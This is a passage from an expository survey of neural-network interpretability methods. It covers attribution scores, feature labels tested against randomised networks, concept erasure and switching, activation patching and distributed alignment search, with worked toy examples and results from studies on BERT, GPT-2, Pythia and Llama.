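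A probe stops at the second step. The third step also uses the later layers, so TCAV can give a low score to a concept that is easy to decode but has no effect on the output. But the score can be misleading if v is the wrong direction. Suppose that x₂ equals x₁ in 90% of the examples for the toy network with output 2·h₁. If v is the difference between the average activations for x₂ = +1 and x₂ = −1, then v = (1.6, 2), because h₁ averages 0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other. The rate in the third step is 1.6 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 3.2 for every input. TCAV would therefore give x₂ a score of 100%, although the output depends only on x₁.

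For a sparse autoencoder feature with weight zᵢ and direction vᵢ, the usual score is

zᵢ × (vᵢ·∇r(h)).

This is gradient times activation again. It estimates how much the output would fall if the feature's weight were set to 0, and it can miss important features in the same way when the output has saturated.

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, extend this approach to chains of features. Nonlinear layers lie between one feature and the next, so a gradient only approximates one feature's effect on the next. The researchers therefore train a replacement model in which sparse features replace the original's feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately. They also fix the attention pattern, which controls how information moves between positions, at its values for the prompt. Each feature's input is then a weighted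 sum of the features before it, and the score for a link is the earlier feature's activation times the connecting weight. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a graph might lead from a feature labelled "Dallas" through one labelled "Texas" to the answer "Austin".

The link scores are exact for the replacement model on that prompt, but the original model may reach "Austin" in another way. Anything the features fail to reconstruct appears in the graph only as an error term. A path through "Texas" is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers can test it by changing the "Texas" feature in the original model.

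### Influence, labels and randomised networks

For a claim such as "the Texas feature contributed to the answer", attribution scores are evidence that the feature contributed, but not that it represents Texas. If the feature responds to any southern state, removing it might still change the answer, but the label "Texas" would be wrong.

Labelling a feature from the examples that activate it most can be unreliable. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people gave very different meanings to the same directions in BERT, depending on which dataset the examples came from. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that this method often produces plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions.

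Randomised networks serve as baselines for probes and can also help to test both influence and labels. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used them to test whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in one test and trained a network on shuffled labels in another. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases. Sharkey and colleagues report that some gradient-based methods gave attributions that depended neither on the model nor on the process that generated the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that saliency maps can still look plausible after randomisation. An edge detector, which needs no classifier, could draw the same outline of an object as a convincing saliency map.

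A method that fails this test can't support a claim about influence. Passing isn't enough to support one, because a score can depend on the weights and still measure their effect badly.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to the labels of sparse autoencoder features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained word embeddings, and others randomised those too. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a language model explain each one from examples of where it was active. They then gave a language model the explanation and texts with certain tokens marked, and asked it to judge whether the marks matched the feature's activity.

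In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Only a control that gave a word a new random embedding each time it occurred scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was larger in the smallest model, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on single-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

Examples from Heap and colleagues show how a feature can get a good label without any concept behind it. In a version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model with random weights and trained embeddings, the language model that wrote the labels described one feature as responding to adjectives of size or to things described by their size. In all three of the top examples shown, the active token is "small". The label predicts where the feature is active, at least in texts like these, but a detector for one word would produce the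 same pattern. The network hasn't learned anything about size that its later layers could use.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the randomised models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in the trained models the spread increased in later layers. Some features in the trained models responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations, which is what we would expect of a more abstract concept. Heap and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may well capture learned computation, but they object to using a high average explanation score as proof. A better test of a "size" label would check whether the feature also responds to "tiny" and "enormous", and whether it doesn't respond when "Small" is a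 surname.

### The same score for opposite behaviours

Even when a feature is labeled correctly, its attribution score may give little information about how the output depends on it. In the saturation example, x has a score of 1 from baseline 0, but small changes to x at x = 2 have no effect. A feature can also score 0 when small changes to it do affect the output. Let f(x) = |x − 1|, which two ReLUs can compute. The output is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so integrated gradients from baseline 0 gives x a score of 0 at x = 2. But any small increase in x from there raises the output by the same amount.

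*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends to any method that is complete, as defined above, and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both meet these conditions.

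Choose any behaviour of the model near the input x as one feature varies, and choose any score for that feature. Bilodeau and colleagues show that some model has both. The construction lets the model behave as chosen near x and then bends it further away, where the baseline lies, until the score comes out at the chosen value. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot tell whether the output rises or falls with the feature. They measure a test that uses the score by its specificity, the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and its sensitivity, the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

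specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no test based on the score can guarantee anything better.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around x, that at least part of the baseline lies outside the region of interest, and that the model class is flexible enough to include the models constructed in the proof. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the last condition. But the theorem is about the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models.

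Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on ordinary trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets (five of tables and three of images). They checked whether the methods could be used to determine if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by moving each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the table datasets, probably because the questions concerned small changes and the networks were fairly simple. On images, every method they tried was close to random guessing.

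These questions concern nearby changes, but the definition of use often concerns a larger one, such as switching a concept from true to false. If the input and the baseline differ only in the feature that carries the concept, integrated gradients measures the effect of that larger change exactly, because completeness makes the feature's score equal to the change in output. But the researcher could get the same number by running the network twice and subtracting, while Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 calls to the network. If many features differ from the baseline at once, completeness fixes only the sum of their scores.

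Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly which change matters, then evaluating the model on inputs that make that change. This can take a lot of computation. For a model with ten features and an output that can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

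### Scoring correlated concepts together

TCAV failed in the toy network because it tested x₂ without taking x₁ into account. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that probes and concept activation vectors generally have this fault. They propose scoring all the concepts together, along with the outcome the model predicts.

The ICON method divides the variance of a layer's activations. It first finds the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It subtracts this pair from the data and finds the next, until a new pair adds little. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by their weights and fits them one at a time, so each is credited only with variance that higher-ranked concepts did not explain. The concepts' shares, the outcome's share and the unexplained remainder add up to 1.

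Rane and colleagues tested ICON on image classifiers for skin cancer. They pasted the outline of a microscope lens into some of the images of melanoma. They examined a model trained without this artifact, which the model therefore could not have learned to rely on, using sets of images in which the correlation between the artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always attributed less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the artifact, but the share attributed by a linear probe rose with the correlation, up to 12%. When they trained models on data in which the artifact did signal melanoma, ICON's share for it at the output grew from about 0 to 43% as the artifact became more predictive.

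Rane and colleagues also examined a model that predicts binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. ICON attributed the final layer mainly to the person's sex, while a probe also gave weight to the outcome and to several facts about health. When they retrained the model on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports the interpretation, based on ICON, that the original model had mostly learned to recognise sex.

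For a model that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, the probe ranked employment status highest after age, but ICON assigned it almost no importance. Employment status is correlated with age, and a statistical test found no significant dependence of the prediction on employment status once age and seven other concepts were held fixed.

ICON reduces false alarms partly by crediting the variance that two concepts share to the one with the larger weight. This is a convention, because the data do not determine which concept should get the credit. A concept that the model uses could therefore get a low score if it overlaps with one that has a larger weight. ICON also assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly, so it can underrate a concept encoded in another way.

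Like Shen and colleagues' encoding probe, ICON measures variance in a layer, not influence on later layers. In the skin cancer experiment, the lens artifact accounted for a share of the variance in the early layers even in the model that ignored it. Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through the layers to see whether it persists to the output. This helps identify concepts the prediction depends on, but it doesn't show which internal state carried them. Rane and colleagues describe ICON as observational and say targeted tests should follow.

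### Using attribution to choose interventions

Defenders of attribution can accept most of these objections and still find it useful. An intervention usually takes one run of the network for each component, and a model may have millions of sparse autoencoder features. Sharkey and colleagues describe gradient-based approximations as faster alternatives that work well in practice. One of them, attribution patching, estimates the effect of replacing a state h with another state h* as

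change in output ≈ (h* − h)·∇r(h).

A single backward pass gives the gradients for every component. The researcher can then rank the components by their estimated effects and carry out the actual replacement for the highest-ranked ones.

Used this way, an attribution score is a prediction of an intervention's effect, which an experiment can prove wrong. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this kind of first-order approximation is sometimes poor. In the saturation example, the estimated effect of replacing x = 2 with 0 is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, but the actual effect is −1. If researchers test only the highest-scoring components, they will find those that have little effect despite a high score, but they will miss any that have a real effect despite a low score, as in this example. They should therefore also intervene on a sample of low-scoring components.

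In a small experiment, Munigety (2026) applied such checks to named features in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The experiment is described in *From Correlation to Cause*, a preprint by a single independent researcher. Munigety gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", and trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the activations of layer 9 at the last token. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was very active when that name was the right answer and barely active when it was the name that appeared twice.

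A natural label for one of these features is "Mary is the recipient", which suggests that the model uses the feature to choose the answer. Munigety tested this by removing features and measuring how much the model still preferred the right name over the wrong one. The measure was the difference between the two names' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. Removing one feature lowered this difference by an average of 0.67, from about 3.7, in sentences where the name in its label was the answer. Other sentences were almost unaffected. So the features influenced the output in the way their labels predict, but only moderately.

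Removing fifteen of these features at once lowered the average difference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still preferred the right name in 98.4% of sentences. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways of solving the task. This is a weak test of redundancy, because each feature matters almost only for its own name, so most of the fifteen were irrelevant to any given sentence. Accuracy was already 98.4% after removing just one feature. A more demanding test would be to remove everything in the layer that carries the name "Mary" when the model processes sentences about Mary.

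The most selective features were not the most influential. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.34. The feature for "Jane" was only about 19 times as active, but removing it lowered the difference by 1.16. Across the ten features that Munigety compared, selectivity and effect correlated at −0.56. Ten features are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result counts against choosing features by selectivity alone.

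Munigety also tried sentences of the form "it was John who handed a drink to". The same features were still strongly active for the right names, so their labels still fitted. But the average effect of removing a feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for the "Sid" feature it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A feature's influence in one kind of sentence is therefore poor evidence of its influence in another, even when it detects the same thing in both.

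## Which interventions test whether the computation depends on a decoded concept?

Munigety removed single features and measured the effect on the output. Researchers have several other ways to edit a concept inside a network, and they support different conclusions. Subject–verb agreement is a good case for comparing them because researchers have tried most of them on it. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", a language model should prefer "locks" to "lock" because the subject, "boy", is singular. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, the plural "keys", would wrongly choose "lock". Probes can decode the subject's number (singular or plural), and interventions can test whether the model uses it to choose the verb form.

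### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about networks with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, often called Pearl's ladder. It has three rungs, which for agreement are:

- Association: do the activations at some layer differ between sentences with singular and plural subjects?
- Intervention: if we change those activations, does the choice of verb form change, on average over many sentences?
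- Counterfactual: in this sentence, where the model chose "locks", would it have chosen "lock" if the state had been different?

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not establish a claim on a higher one. Probe accuracy and feature labels based on the texts that activate a feature are on the first rung, association. An ablation that lowers accuracy over a test set is on the second, intervention. The claim "The model wrote 'locks' here because it registered a singular subject" is on the third, counterfactuals, because it is about a single case.

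Counterfactual questions, the third rung, are hard to answer in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated under the same conditions. They are easier to answer for networks, since a researcher can run the same sentence again with one state changed. But it is hard to know which change corresponds to "if the subject had been plural", because a plural subject would have altered many states and the researcher has to decide which of them to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues consider it an open question under which conditions patching a transformer answers a true counterfactual question.

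Joshi and colleagues also compared wording with evidence in 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half the claims could be read as belonging to a higher rung than their evidence. To make the comparison, they assigned verbs such as "encodes" to rungs. They accept that some of this wording may just be convention, so the count is better evidence of loose language than of false findings.

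### Erasing a concept

The simplest intervention uses the probe's own direction. Train a linear probe for number, rescale its weights to a vector w of length 1, and suppose that high scores mean "plural". Then replace h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

For w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the score w·h is 2. Subtracting the part of h along w gives h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 0, and the part of h at right angles to w is unchanged. If the model now often chooses the wrong verb form, that supports the claim that it uses something along w.

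If projecting out a probe's direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still be using a second copy of the same information that the projection left intact. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP; Ravfogel et al., 2020) therefore repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction, until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common label. By then it may have removed hundreds of directions, along with any other information they carried.

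*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a formula. It finds the smallest change to the activations that leaves them with zero covariance with the concept. One version uses the label z of each sentence:

h′ = h − Σ_hz Σ_zz⁺ (z − E[z]).

Here E[z] is the average label, Σ_hz is the covariance between activations and label, and Σ_zz⁺ is the (pseudo-)inverse of the label's variance. If z is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and both are equally common, this simplifies to

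h′ = h − z(m₊ − m₋)/2,

where m₊ and m₋ are the average activations for plural and singular subjects. Each group moves halfway towards the other, so that their averages coincide.

The more common version doesn't need to know the label of the sentence it edits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that all directions vary equally and independently, P keeps only the part in which the two groups differ on average, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For activations that already have this shape and average zero, the formula reduces to the simple projection, with w pointing from one group's average to the other's. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a result of this kind for the erasure used in steering, where researchers change a model's behaviour by editing its activations.

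Zero covariance still doesn't make the activations independent of the concept. Suppose an activation after erasure is −1 or +1 for singular subjects and −2 or +2 for plural ones, with equal probability. Its average is 0 in both cases, so its covariance with grammatical number is 0, but its absolute value still identifies whether the subject is singular or plural. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that nonlinear predictors may recover a concept after LEACE for this reason. Later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so if the model still chooses the right verb after LEACE, it may be using number in a form the erasure missed.

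### What erasure showed in BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether BERT relies on a grammatical property. They removed the property from BERT's final activations with INLP and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Because any deletion can do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they supplied the property's true value as an extra input and retrained the output step. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the drop.

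Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, in a setting where it could see the word it had to predict. The table shows the effect of removing each of six properties.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy of guessing the most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
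| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The results for part of speech are good evidence that BERT uses it, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions, and supplying the tags again restored the accuracy. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, even though accuracy fell further when they were removed. BERT's activation vectors have only 768 entries, so INLP had removed nearly everything, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Supplying the relations again brought accuracy back to only 73.8%.

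Probes could decode phrase boundaries well from BERT's final layer, but removing this information did not harm its word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using it in earlier layers. When they repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered word accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9% and 56.2% respectively. So even for the final layer, it would be too strong to say that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries.

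The paper's best-known finding is that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance, measured by the loss of word accuracy (p = 0.871). The individual cases support the warning against inferring one from the other, but the correlation is weak evidence because it covers only six properties and compares raw accuracies on tasks with between 2 and 45 labels. If we subtract the accuracy of guessing the most common label, the figures in the table give a rank correlation of about 0.77. Six properties are too few to rule out chance, but this result hardly suggests that probe accuracy and importance are unrelated.

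In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested the choice between verb forms such as "goes" and "go", which depends on number, rather than general word prediction, which draws on many properties at once. They applied INLP to BERT at the subject and masked verb positions and measured how often BERT still preferred the correct form.

Erasing grammatical number at the subject harmed agreement in layers up to the eighth, while erasing it at the verb harmed agreement only after the ninth, as we would expect if the information moves from the subject to the verb between those layers. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when the verb position was blocked from reading the subject directly, but by up to 40 points when every position was blocked. Much of the information therefore seems to reach the verb through other words.

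Probes decode number almost perfectly from both nouns and verbs, but Lasri and colleagues found that BERT's agreement did not suffer when they erased the verb directions from the subject or the noun directions from the verb position. BERT therefore encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs. The result also makes it unlikely that INLP harms agreement just by damaging the vector. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together was also highly accurate, but erasing its directions at the verb position had little effect. A probe can therefore decode a concept that the model uses without finding the directions the model uses for it.

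Even with these controls, erasure removes the concept's value without replacing it with a false one, so it cannot test whether a false value would make BERT give the matching wrong answer.

### Switching the concept to its opposite value

Instead of deleting the score along w, a researcher can reverse it:

h′ = h − 2(w·h + b)w.

With b = 0 and the vectors from before, h′ = (2, 1) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2), so the score goes from 2 to −2 and the probe now predicts "singular". AlterRep (Ravfogel et al., 2021) does something similar with all the directions that INLP finds, pushing the state to the other side of each probe's boundary by an adjustable amount. *MidSteer* describes switching for a whole set of activations as reversing the sign of their covariance with the concept, whereas LEACE sets that covariance to zero.

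If changing a model's encoding of the subject from singular to plural makes it choose "lock" after "The boy with the keys", that is stronger evidence that the model uses grammatical number than an increase in errors would be. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao (2023) reports that editing a linear encoding of the subject's number changes BERT's verb forms predictably. The encoding starts at the subject and moves to the verb, as in the experiments by Lasri and colleagues. In sentences with other clues to the subject's number, such as a second verb that agrees with it, the encoding also spreads to other positions in the middle layers.

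Hao distinguishes a linear encoding that influences behaviour from one that determines it. If flipping the encoding changes the verb only occasionally, the verb must depend mostly on other states, perhaps in a nonlinear format. Hao argues that BERT's linear encoding of subject number determines the verb form.

Even if the switch succeeds, the direction may mix the subject's number with a correlated property, such as the number of the nearest noun. Simple arithmetic may also produce a vector that no real sentence would produce, in which case the model's output may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

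### Patching from a matched sentence

Patching avoids invented values because the new state comes from a real sentence. For example, the researcher can take the state at "dogs" in "The dogs that the cat sees" and insert it at "dog" in "The dog that the cat sees". If the model then gives a plural verb a higher probability than a singular one, something in the inserted state is enough to change the prediction. The sentences need to match in other respects because a whole state carries over everything that differs between them. A patch from "The teachers in the park" would change the noun as well as its number.

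Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, patched single sparse autoencoder features between such pairs. They worked mainly with Pythia-70m and checked the results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They measured the model's preference for singular forms across 367 verbs, so that they would be studying agreement and not just the word "is". Their score also penalised edits that made verbs as a whole more or less likely, since a change of number should affect only the verb's form.

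They express the effect as a fraction of the full difference between the two sentences. For a plural sentence with a feature set to its singular value,

strength = (score after patching − plural score) / (singular score − plural score).

If the preference for singular verbs is 2 in the singular sentence, −1 in the plural one, and 0.5 in the plural one after patching, the strength is (0.5 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.5. The patch has moved the preference halfway toward its value in the singular sentence. The reverse measure applies to a singular sentence patched with a plural value.

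Changing a number feature often has a larger effect in one direction than in the other. In Solinsky and Pakhomov's tests on sentences with a relative clause after the subject, lowering the most influential word-embedding feature in Pythia-70m moved plural sentences 64% of the way to singular verbs, while raising it moved singular sentences only 21% of the way to plural verbs. The corresponding figures were 56% and 26% for Gemma, but 46% and 69% for Llama. Almost all the influential features they found in the embeddings marked plural nouns, and only one, in Llama, marked singular nouns. They conclude that these models mostly treat singular as the default and mark only the plural. Reversing a score treats singular as the opposite of plural, but in a model with a singular default, removing the plural mark may be enough.

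In Pythia-70m, more features marked plural nouns than affected the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov also confirmed a problem with gradients described in the previous section. When they selected candidates by gradient in the two larger models, they missed some important embedding features, which they found only by testing every feature.

### Swapping a learned subspace

A whole state carries more than number, while a single feature may carry only part of it. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues described in a paper published in 2024, learns which part of the state to swap. Let h be the state in the sentence under study, h* the state in another sentence, and P the projection onto a chosen subspace. The new state is

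h′ = h + P(h* − h).

The new state has h*'s values inside the subspace and h's values everywhere else. If the subspace is a single direction, given by the unit vector w, the new state is h + (w·h* − w·h)w. If h scores 2 along w and h* scores −1.4, the new state scores −1.4 and is otherwise the same as h.

To choose the subspace, the researcher writes a small causal model of the task. Here the model has two steps, determining the subject's number N and then choosing the verb form that agrees with N. The researcher then adjusts P by gradient descent so that swapping the subspace has the same effect on the network's output as swapping N has on the causal model's output. The causal model is called a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree under all such swaps. In practice, researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps on which the two agree.

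This method requires a precise prediction for each pair of sentences, so it can distinguish rival hypotheses. Suppose we copy the subspace's state from "The girls near the car" into "The boy near the tree". If the subspace carries the subject's number, the model should choose a plural verb. If it carries the number of the nearest noun, the verb should stay singular, because "car" and "tree" are both singular.

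The accuracy needs a baseline, as probe accuracy does. If the two subjects are both singular or both plural in half of the pairs, the correct output for those pairs is the original one, and an intervention that does nothing scores 50%. Researchers should report results separately for pairs whose subjects differ in number. They should also test the subspace on new nouns and sentence types, because the search selects it for its effect on the output. Even then, a high score shows only that the subspace can control the verb as predicted, and the intervention may work by a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

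### Completeness and selectivity

All of these methods need to change the target concept fully and leave other concepts alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call these requirements completeness and selectivity in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They measured both in BERT for edits to whether the subject is singular or plural. For selectivity, the concept that should stay the same was whether a non-subject noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in the example, is singular or plural.

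To check an edit, they trained separate validation probes, on data that played no part in designing the edits and in which the two numbers were independent. Let δ be the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which for two labels is the difference in the probability of either label. For a switch to plural, completeness is

1 − δ(probe's prediction after the edit, certainty of "plural").

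If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the edit, completeness is 0.9. Erasure aims for a probability of 0.5 for each value, and the formula doubles the distance from 0.5 so that completeness still ranges from 0 to 1. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 after erasure, the distance is 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

Selectivity compares the probe for the other concept before and after the edit:

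1 − δ(prediction after, prediction before)/m,

where m is the largest change possible. If the probability that the nearest noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, then δ = 0.2, m = 0.8 and selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low. An edit that changes nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability of 0.

Canby and colleagues tuned six methods for the highest reliability. RLACE is another linear method of erasure, and the last three methods in the table adjust h by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe until it predicts the opposite number. These are the results for BERT's final layer:

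| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, so the large gap between the two methods comes from how each uses the probes' directions. AlterRep was the most reliable method in the last three layers, but the nonlinear switches did better in the first nine, perhaps because BERT encodes grammatical number less linearly there. No method was reliable in every layer.

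Erasure's low completeness may partly reflect how it was measured. Every English subject in this task is singular or plural, so no sentence produces a state without number. The validation probes were therefore never trained on such a state, and their predictions on erased states may be arbitrary. Canby and colleagues consider this explanation likely, but conclude that erasure itself is poorly defined, because the model must also process erased states without having been trained on subjects that lack number. Switching number, however, corresponds to a real change in the sentence, such as replacing "boy" with "boys".

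Stronger edits are usually more complete but less selective. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that this weakens the argument that the model uses the concept, because a change in behaviour after a strong but unselective edit could come from the target concept or from damage to other information. High selectivity in these experiments is also limited evidence, because it is measured on only one other concept. For example, an edit could leave the nearest noun's number intact and still disturb the verb's tense.

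*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70m, and compares its own method, HDMI, with AlterRep, FGSM and PGD. It tests them on the agreement sentences from the BERT experiments and on CausalGym, a collection of grammatical tests for causal methods. HDMI reached perfect completeness and usually the highest reliability, but FGSM was more selective on one agreement test. HDMI's developers ran this comparison, and the scores still depend on validation probes. A dataset called RAVEL plays a similar role for swaps between sentences.

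### Necessity, sufficiency and the predicted change

Patching a plural state into a singular sentence tests whether the state is sufficient for a plural verb, which it is if the model then chooses one. Erasing the state tests whether it is necessary, which it is if the model can no longer choose the right verb form. Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often patch a component successfully and then call it "the mechanism", which implies that the component is also necessary and that no other could have the same effect.

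Solinsky and Pakhomov found that raising one feature in Pythia-70m at the end of sentence openings such as "The man that the dog sees" strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. But the feature's normal values followed the number of "dog", the noun inside the clause, not that of the subject, "man". They conclude that the model doesn't use this feature for agreement with the subject in such sentences, even though raising it is enough to promote plural verbs. They therefore also require that a feature normally take clearly different values after singular and plural subjects.

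Tests of necessity can make a part seem necessary when it isn't, because removing it can disrupt other parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing properly, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden loss evidently disrupts other regions that can function without the silenced one.

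Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether changing it affects behaviour) from its causal role (what it does). To establish a role, they recommend first deriving predictions from the hypothesis, including predictions about what should not change. If a state encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, changing it from singular to plural should change the verb from "locks" to "lock", and changing it from plural to singular should do the reverse. The verb's meaning and the model's record of the nearest noun should stay the same.

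A change in the predicted direction is the strongest evidence because damage rarely produces it. Before any edit, BERT chose the right form in 98.6% of Canby and colleagues' test sentences. If an edit had only destroyed information about the subject's number, BERT would have had to guess between two forms and would still have been right about half the time. After AlterRep switched the number in the final layer, accuracy fell by nearly 100 percentage points at most settings, so BERT was almost always choosing the wrong form, the one that agreed with the edited number.

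Even this result doesn't fully establish what the state represents. Just before the output, "the subject is plural" and "a plural verb comes next" are true together in every ordinary sentence, so an edit to either would have the same effect on the verb. An edit at the subject's own position, in an early layer, is more informative because the model hasn't reached the verb yet. If the state there represents the subject's number, the same edit should also change other words that depend on it, for example from "itself" to "themselves".

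## When does a successful or failed intervention mislead?

An edit can change a model's output in the predicted way by acting through a part of the network that does nothing on ordinary inputs. This result is a false positive, because the model doesn't use the concept there. False negatives also occur, because a model may use a concept and still give the same answer after a researcher removes it from one place.

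### Patching through a silent unit

Suppose a layer has two units, a and b. Unit a is +1 when a sentence is true and −1 when it is false, but its outgoing weights are all zero. The network's output is y = b, and b is 0 on every ordinary input, so the output is 0 whether the sentence is true or false.

Now patch from a true sentence, with activations (1, 0), into a false one, with activations (−1, 0), along the direction w = (1, 1)/√2. The two states score 1/√2 and −1/√2 along w, which is a difference of √2, so the new state is

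h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The patch along w changes the output from 0 to 1, but only because it turns a difference in a into a change in b. Patching a alone gives (1, 0), patching b alone leaves (−1, 0), and replacing both units gives (1, 0), so the output is 0 in all three cases. The patch along w doesn't show use as defined earlier, which requires changing only the state that carries the concept. A researcher who had searched for directions that change the output would probably still conclude that w carries truth and that the network uses it.

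Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and report an example in GPT-2 Small. The model and task are the same as in Munigety's experiment, where "Mary" was the right name and "John" the repeated one. To choose "Mary", the model detects whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads, which move information between positions, add this signal to the running total in layers 7 and 8, and later heads read it. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes very little to the task.

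Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find two directions that would switch the signal, one inside that block and one in the running total after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference disappears on average, and above 100% it reverses.

| Place | Direction found (%) | Only the part that later weights read (%) | Whole state (%) |
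|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 46.7 | 13.5 | −8 |
| Running total | 140.7 | 127.5 | 123.6 |

The block's 3,072 units feed into only 768 output numbers, so there are at least 2,304 dimensions along which a change has no effect on anything later. Most of the effect of the block's direction depended on its overlap with these unread dimensions. Replacing the whole block's state had no such effect, and even slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. For the running total, all three patches worked. (There, "read" means read by the three heads most responsible for choosing the name.)

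Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks between a component that writes a concept and one that reads it. The block's units will vary with the concept because their input contains it, and some direction in the block will be able to write the concept back into the running total. A search can then combine the two. Makelov and colleagues found a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

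### Are these directions really illusions?

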